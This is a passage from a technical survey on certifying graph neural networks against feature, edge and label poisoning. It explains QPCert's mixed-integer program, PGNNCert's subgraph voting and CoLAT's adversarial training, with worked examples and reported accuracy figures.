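$$\tfrac12\|W_{\text{last}}\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-y_i f_i).$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, and $C$ sets how much the fit to their labels counts relative to the penalty. Earlier work had shown that an infinitely wide neural network trained this way converges to the same solution as an SVM with the network's NTK as its kernel. Gosch and colleagues extended the result to GNNs. The score of a test node $t$ is therefore

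$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\alpha_i Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C,$$

where training determines only the $m$ numbers $\alpha_i$, one per labelled node. They have no formula like the one for ridge regression, but they have to satisfy the optimality conditions

$$y_i f_i = 1 + u_i - v_i, \qquad u_i\alpha_i = 0, \qquad v_i(C-\alpha_i) = 0,$$

with $u_i$ and $v_i$ at least zero. These conditions leave three possibilities for a labelled node:

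| Position of the labelled node | $y_i f_i$ | $u_i$ | $v_i$ | $\alpha_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, beyond the margin | above 1 | positive | 0 | 0 |
| On the margin | 1 | 0 | 0 | between 0 and $C$ |
| Inside the margin or misclassified | below 1 | 0 | positive | $C$ |

The SVM's training problem is convex, so any values that satisfy the conditions are optimal. Several choices of $\alpha$ may satisfy them, but all give the same predictions, so it no longer matters which trained model the attacker faces. The conditions can therefore replace the training run without changing the solution. Mei and Zhu had already made this replacement for SVMs but solved the resulting problem only approximately.

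The products in the conditions still make the problem hard. To get rid of $u_i\alpha_i = 0$, Gosch and colleagues introduce a variable $s_i$ that is either 0 or 1 and require

$$u_i \le M s_i, \qquad \alpha_i \le C(1-s_i).$$

If $s_i=0$, then $u_i=0$, and if $s_i=1$, then $\alpha_i=0$. A second binary variable enforces $v_i(C-\alpha_i)=0$ in the same way. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as any value $u_i$ needs to take, since a smaller $M$ would exclude real attacks without warning. Checking that $M$ is large enough is in general at least as hard as solving the bilevel problem, but here known bounds on $\alpha$ and the kernel give a safe value.

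Those limits on the kernel also describe the attacker. Node features enter the kernel only through the inner products of pairs of feature vectors. If the attacker can change every feature of node $i$ by at most $\delta$ and cannot change node $j$, then their inner product changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of $j$'s features. Gosch and colleagues carry such bounds through the kernel formula to get a lowest value $Q^L_{ij}$ and a highest value $Q^U_{ij}$ for every entry. They then replace the product $\alpha_jQ_{ij}$ with a new variable $Z_{ij}$ that only has to satisfy

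$$\alpha_j Q^L_{ij} \le Z_{ij} \le \alpha_j Q^U_{ij}.$$

All constraints are now linear, and some variables can only be 0 or 1. This is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a standard type of problem for which good commercial solvers exist. Its objective is to minimise

$$\mathrm{sign}(\hat p_t)\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i Z_{ti},$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the test node's score on clean data. If the minimum is positive, the prediction is certified.

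A case with one labelled node can be worked by hand. Let its label be +1 and let $C=1$. On clean data, the node's kernel entry with itself is 1 and its entry with the test node is 0.5, so training gives $\alpha=1$ and a test score of 0.5. Suppose the attacker can move the first entry anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The optimality conditions then restrict $\alpha$ to values between 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 and 1. The score cannot fall below 0.83 × 0.2 ≈ 0.17, so the attacker cannot flip the prediction. With a larger $\delta$, the lower bound on the second entry might be −0.1, in which case the minimum score would also be −0.1 and the proof would fail.

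### What a positive minimum proves

Let $v^*$ be the lowest value that the objective can take over all changes the attacker may really make. An attack tries some of those changes and returns the lowest value it finds, so it can only overestimate $v^*$. The program covers all of them and some impossible ones besides, so it can only underestimate $v^*$:

$$v_{\text{MILP}} \le v^* \le v_{\text{attack}}.$$

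If an attack fails, $v_{\text{attack}}$ is positive, but $v^*$ may still be negative because a better attack may exist. If the program's minimum is positive, so is $v^*$, and no attack can succeed. The solver can establish this without trying every combination of the binary variables. It fixes some of them, computes a lower bound over the remaining possibilities, and discards that branch if the bound is too high for the branch to affect the result.

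A zone of uncertainty lies between the two, where the program's minimum is negative but no known attack works. It exists because the program bounds each kernel entry separately. Suppose the attacker controls a node with feature 1, and two other nodes have features 1 and −1. Raising the controlled feature to 1.1 gives the products 1.1 and −1.1. The separate bounds also allow 1.1 together with −0.9, which no feature value can produce. Gosch and colleagues measured this zone with an attack that differentiates through the SVM's training. On small synthetic graphs, the gap between the attack's results and the certificate's was small for small $\delta$ and widened as $\delta$ grew.

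### The reach of QPCert

The certificate covers node features but not edges, which Gosch and colleagues leave as an open problem. Flipping an edge changes the normalised adjacency matrix, which multiplies the features from both sides at every layer, so bounds on individual entries would quickly become too loose to be useful.

Strictly, the guarantee also holds only for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has $h$ units, the outputs differ from the SVM's by order $\ln h/\sqrt{h}$, with probability approaching 1 as $h$ grows. But Sabanayagam and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the constants in such bounds, so nobody can compute the bounds for a particular model. Someone with a GCN of 64 hidden units therefore can't tell whether the certificate applies to it. All the reported results come from SVMs with the GNNs' kernels, not from trained GNNs.

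The size of the program depends mainly on the number of labelled nodes. With $m$ labelled nodes, it has $(m+1)^2+5m$ variables, of which $2m$ are binary, so 20 labelled nodes give 541 variables and 140 give 20,581. Problems with several classes require a separate program for each class.

Most experiments therefore used two classes with ten labels each. One dataset, Cora-MLb, contains the 1,235 nodes in the two largest classes of Cora-ML. Certifying one node typically took between a few seconds and a minute. Gosch and colleagues also tested 100 nodes on the full Cora-ML with 140 labels, and each took between a minute and ten hours on two processors.

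On Cora-MLb and a similar subset of Wikipedia articles, QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could change every labelled node by up to $\delta$. Certificates that let the attacker rewrite the controlled nodes completely would certify none here. All the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores edges. On Cora-MLb, almost all kept this lead up to $\delta=0.1$ when the attacker could change only unlabelled nodes, which the network that ignores edges does not use in training. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so part of this lead probably reflects the GNNs' better accuracy on clean data.

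On synthetic graphs of 200 nodes, more edges made a GCN more robust to small feature changes but less robust to changes above $\delta=0.05$, possibly because many neighbours average out small changes but spread large ones to more nodes. Comparisons between architectures are less reliable. The linearised GCN did especially well, but its kernel bounds are tighter than those of models with a ReLU, so it may just be easier to certify rather than more robust.

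On the full Cora-ML graph, the certificate held only for smaller changes. When the attacker controlled 5% of the unlabelled nodes, only the linearised GCN did better than the network without edges.

### An exact certificate for flipped labels

For label poisoning, the zone of uncertainty disappears. The features and edges stay fixed, so the kernel is a known matrix. The only unknown products involve a label $\tilde y_i$, which is +1 or −1, and a number such as $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace $\tilde y_i\alpha_i$ with a variable $z_i$ and require

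$$|z_i| \le \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i - z_i \le C(1-\tilde y_i), \qquad \alpha_i + z_i \le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

The inequalities force $z_i = \alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i = 1$ and $z_i = -\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i = -1$. Every feasible solution therefore satisfies $z_i = \tilde y_i \alpha_i$, so the program's minimum equals $v^*$. A positive minimum proves that the prediction is safe, while a negative one proves that it is not, because the solution contains labels that change the prediction. Solving the program for the certificate therefore also gives an optimal attack on the infinitely wide model.

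The single-node version checks whether any allowed set of label flips can change one given prediction. On Cora-MLb, with 20 labeled nodes, a 5% budget allows one flip. Against one flip, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for the network without edges. APPNP is a GNN that computes predictions from the features and then spreads them along the edges. With four flips, the attacker could change any single prediction of any tested model.

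Fewer predictions are safe when there are more classes. On Citeseer, with 120 labels and six classes, a GCN was 66% accurate on clean data, but only 10.7% of its predictions were both correct and safe from one flipped label, and none were both correct and safe from two. The linearised GCN was 65.3% accurate on clean data, with 35.3% of its predictions both correct and safe from one flip and 9.3% from two.

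These figures exaggerate the threat from a global attacker, because each node faces the set of flips that is worst for it. Suppose flipping label 1 changes only node A and flipping label 2 changes only node B. An attacker with one flip can change either node, so neither is safe on its own, but one of the two always survives. The second version of the certificate takes this into account by choosing a single set of flips for the whole test set. It gives every test node $t$ a binary variable $c_t$, which is 1 if the prediction changes, and maximises their sum. For a node with a positive clean score, the constraints are

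$$p_t \le h_t(1-c_t), \qquad p_t \ge l_t c_t,$$

where $l_t$ and $h_t$ are the lowest and highest scores the node could possibly get. If $c_t=1$, the score has to be zero or negative, and if $c_t=0$, it has to be zero or positive. This is the global attacker's problem as originally posed, with the actual number of changed predictions in place of a cross-entropy and with training solved exactly.

The table shows the percentage of predictions on Cora-MLb that no single set of flips could change, averaged over five splits with 50 test nodes each. The last row gives the GCN's results on the two largest classes of Citeseer.

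| Model | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | 6 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Linearised GCN | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| Network without edges | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 21.6 | 6.8 |

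With four label flips on Cora-MLb, the single-node certificate guarantees none of the GCN's predictions, while the certificate for the whole test set guarantees that 43.6% stay unchanged. Flipping two of the 20 labels can still change 44% of the predictions.

Sabanayagam and colleagues rank the architectures by these results and find that the ranking depends on the dataset. On Cora-MLb, the differences between the GNNs are mostly smaller than the standard deviations, which reach 12 points. The clearest difference is on synthetic graphs, where the linearised GCN kept 82.3% of its predictions after three flips and the ordinary GCN kept 48.0%.

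They also found that robustness on Cora-MLb barely changes between three and six flips, but could not explain why. A few flips may be enough to make the model assign every node to one class. Nodes already in that class would keep their predictions, and with two classes of similar size they would make up somewhat less than half of the test set. To change those predictions too, the attacker would have to reverse the two classes, which takes many more flips. This would also explain why the network without edges shows a similar plateau, but nobody has tested this explanation.

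The single-node program took seconds to minutes on the two-class graphs and up to half an hour on Citeseer. The program for the whole test set took 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, three days. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that trying every possible set of flips instead is infeasible beyond one or two flips. That seems too pessimistic for 20 labels and two classes, which allow only about a million labellings. Training an SVM on every labelling would take under 20 minutes at a millisecond each. But on Citeseer there are about 57 trillion ways to change exactly six labels, so the program is needed there.

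The exact certificate was too slow on the full Cora-ML. A relaxed version, which lets the attacker choose different flips for each class's classifier, took about 20 minutes per node. At that rate, certifying the 2,740 unlabelled nodes one by one would take 38 days. On Citeseer, where both versions ran, their results differed by at most 0.7 points.

### Certifying edge changes by voting

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* presents PGNNCert, a different kind of certificate that covers edge changes because it does not model training. PGNNCert divides the edges among $S$ subgraphs, trains a separate classifier on each, and assigns every node the class with the most votes. A hash function turns the names of an edge's two nodes into a fixed but arbitrary number, which determines the edge's subgraph. Inserting or deleting an edge therefore changes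 only one subgraph. As long as training is deterministic, the classifiers for all other subgraphs stay exactly the same.

The proof only requires counting votes. Suppose 22 of 30 classifiers vote for one class and 8 for another. Each changed edge can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 14 by at most two. After six changes the winner still leads by at least 16 to 14. A seventh could produce a tie, which goes to the class with the smaller index.

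The same argument covers added or deleted nodes and changed features, because every edge at an affected node counts against the attacker's budget. It holds for any GNN, whatever its width or training loss, so it avoids most of QPCert's restrictions. The paper reports clearly better results than earlier certified defences against injected nodes.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a GNN trained on the whole graph. With 30 subgraphs, the vote can tolerate at most 15 changed edges, and only if all the classifiers agree. Withstanding the 399 flips of a 5% budget on Cora-ML would require at least 798 subgraphs with about ten edges each. Classifiers trained on so few edges would hardly use the graph, which is the reason for using a GNN. Like QPCert, the certificate treats each node separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on it.

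### Adversarial training against flipped labels

Certificates are still too slow or too weak for most graphs, so researchers continue to develop defences without proofs. CoLAT, a training method that *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* describes, prepares a GNN for poisoned labels by flipping more of them during training. Its starting point is the problem

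$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde Y} \frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{i\in V_L} \ell(p_i,\tilde y_i),$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and the new labels $\tilde Y$ may differ from the given ones on at most $k$ nodes. As in other adversarial training, the flips come second here, after the weights, whereas in a real poisoning attack they come first.

CoLAT chooses the nodes and their new labels in two separate steps instead of solving the inner problem. A separate GNN learns a unit vector $z_i$ for each node. An edge between nodes with the same label adds $1-z_i^\top z_j$ to this network's loss, which rewards similar vectors. An edge between nodes with different labels adds $\max(0, z_i^\top z_j - \gamma)$, which penalises vectors whose similarity exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. A node's inconsistency score is the average of these terms over its edges.

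Suppose a node and its neighbours all have the same label, the node's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to each neighbour's vector, and $\gamma=0.5$. The node's score is 0.1. If an attacker flips the node's label, the score rises to 0.4 unless the network learns to move the vectors apart. In each round, the method takes the $k$ labelled nodes with the highest scores, gives each the label to which the classifier currently assigns the lowest probability, trains the classifier on the updated labels and recomputes the scores.

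The paper argues that this also repairs some poisoned labels. That is plausible with two classes, because flipping a poisoned label again restores the true one. It is less likely with more classes, because the classifier often assigns a fairly high probability to a node's true class, so the least likely class will usually be another wrong one.

The scores also depend on having labels at both ends of an edge. If a random 10% of Cora-ML's nodes have labels, only about 80 of its 7,981 edges join two labelled nodes, so the separate network must either learn from very few edges or rely on predicted labels for the rest.

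The paper reports that CoLAT consistently outperformed existing defences on datasets ranging from Cora-ML to ogbn-arxiv, which is far too large for the exact certificate. The attacks tested included those of Lingam and colleagues, but none were designed specifically against CoLAT.
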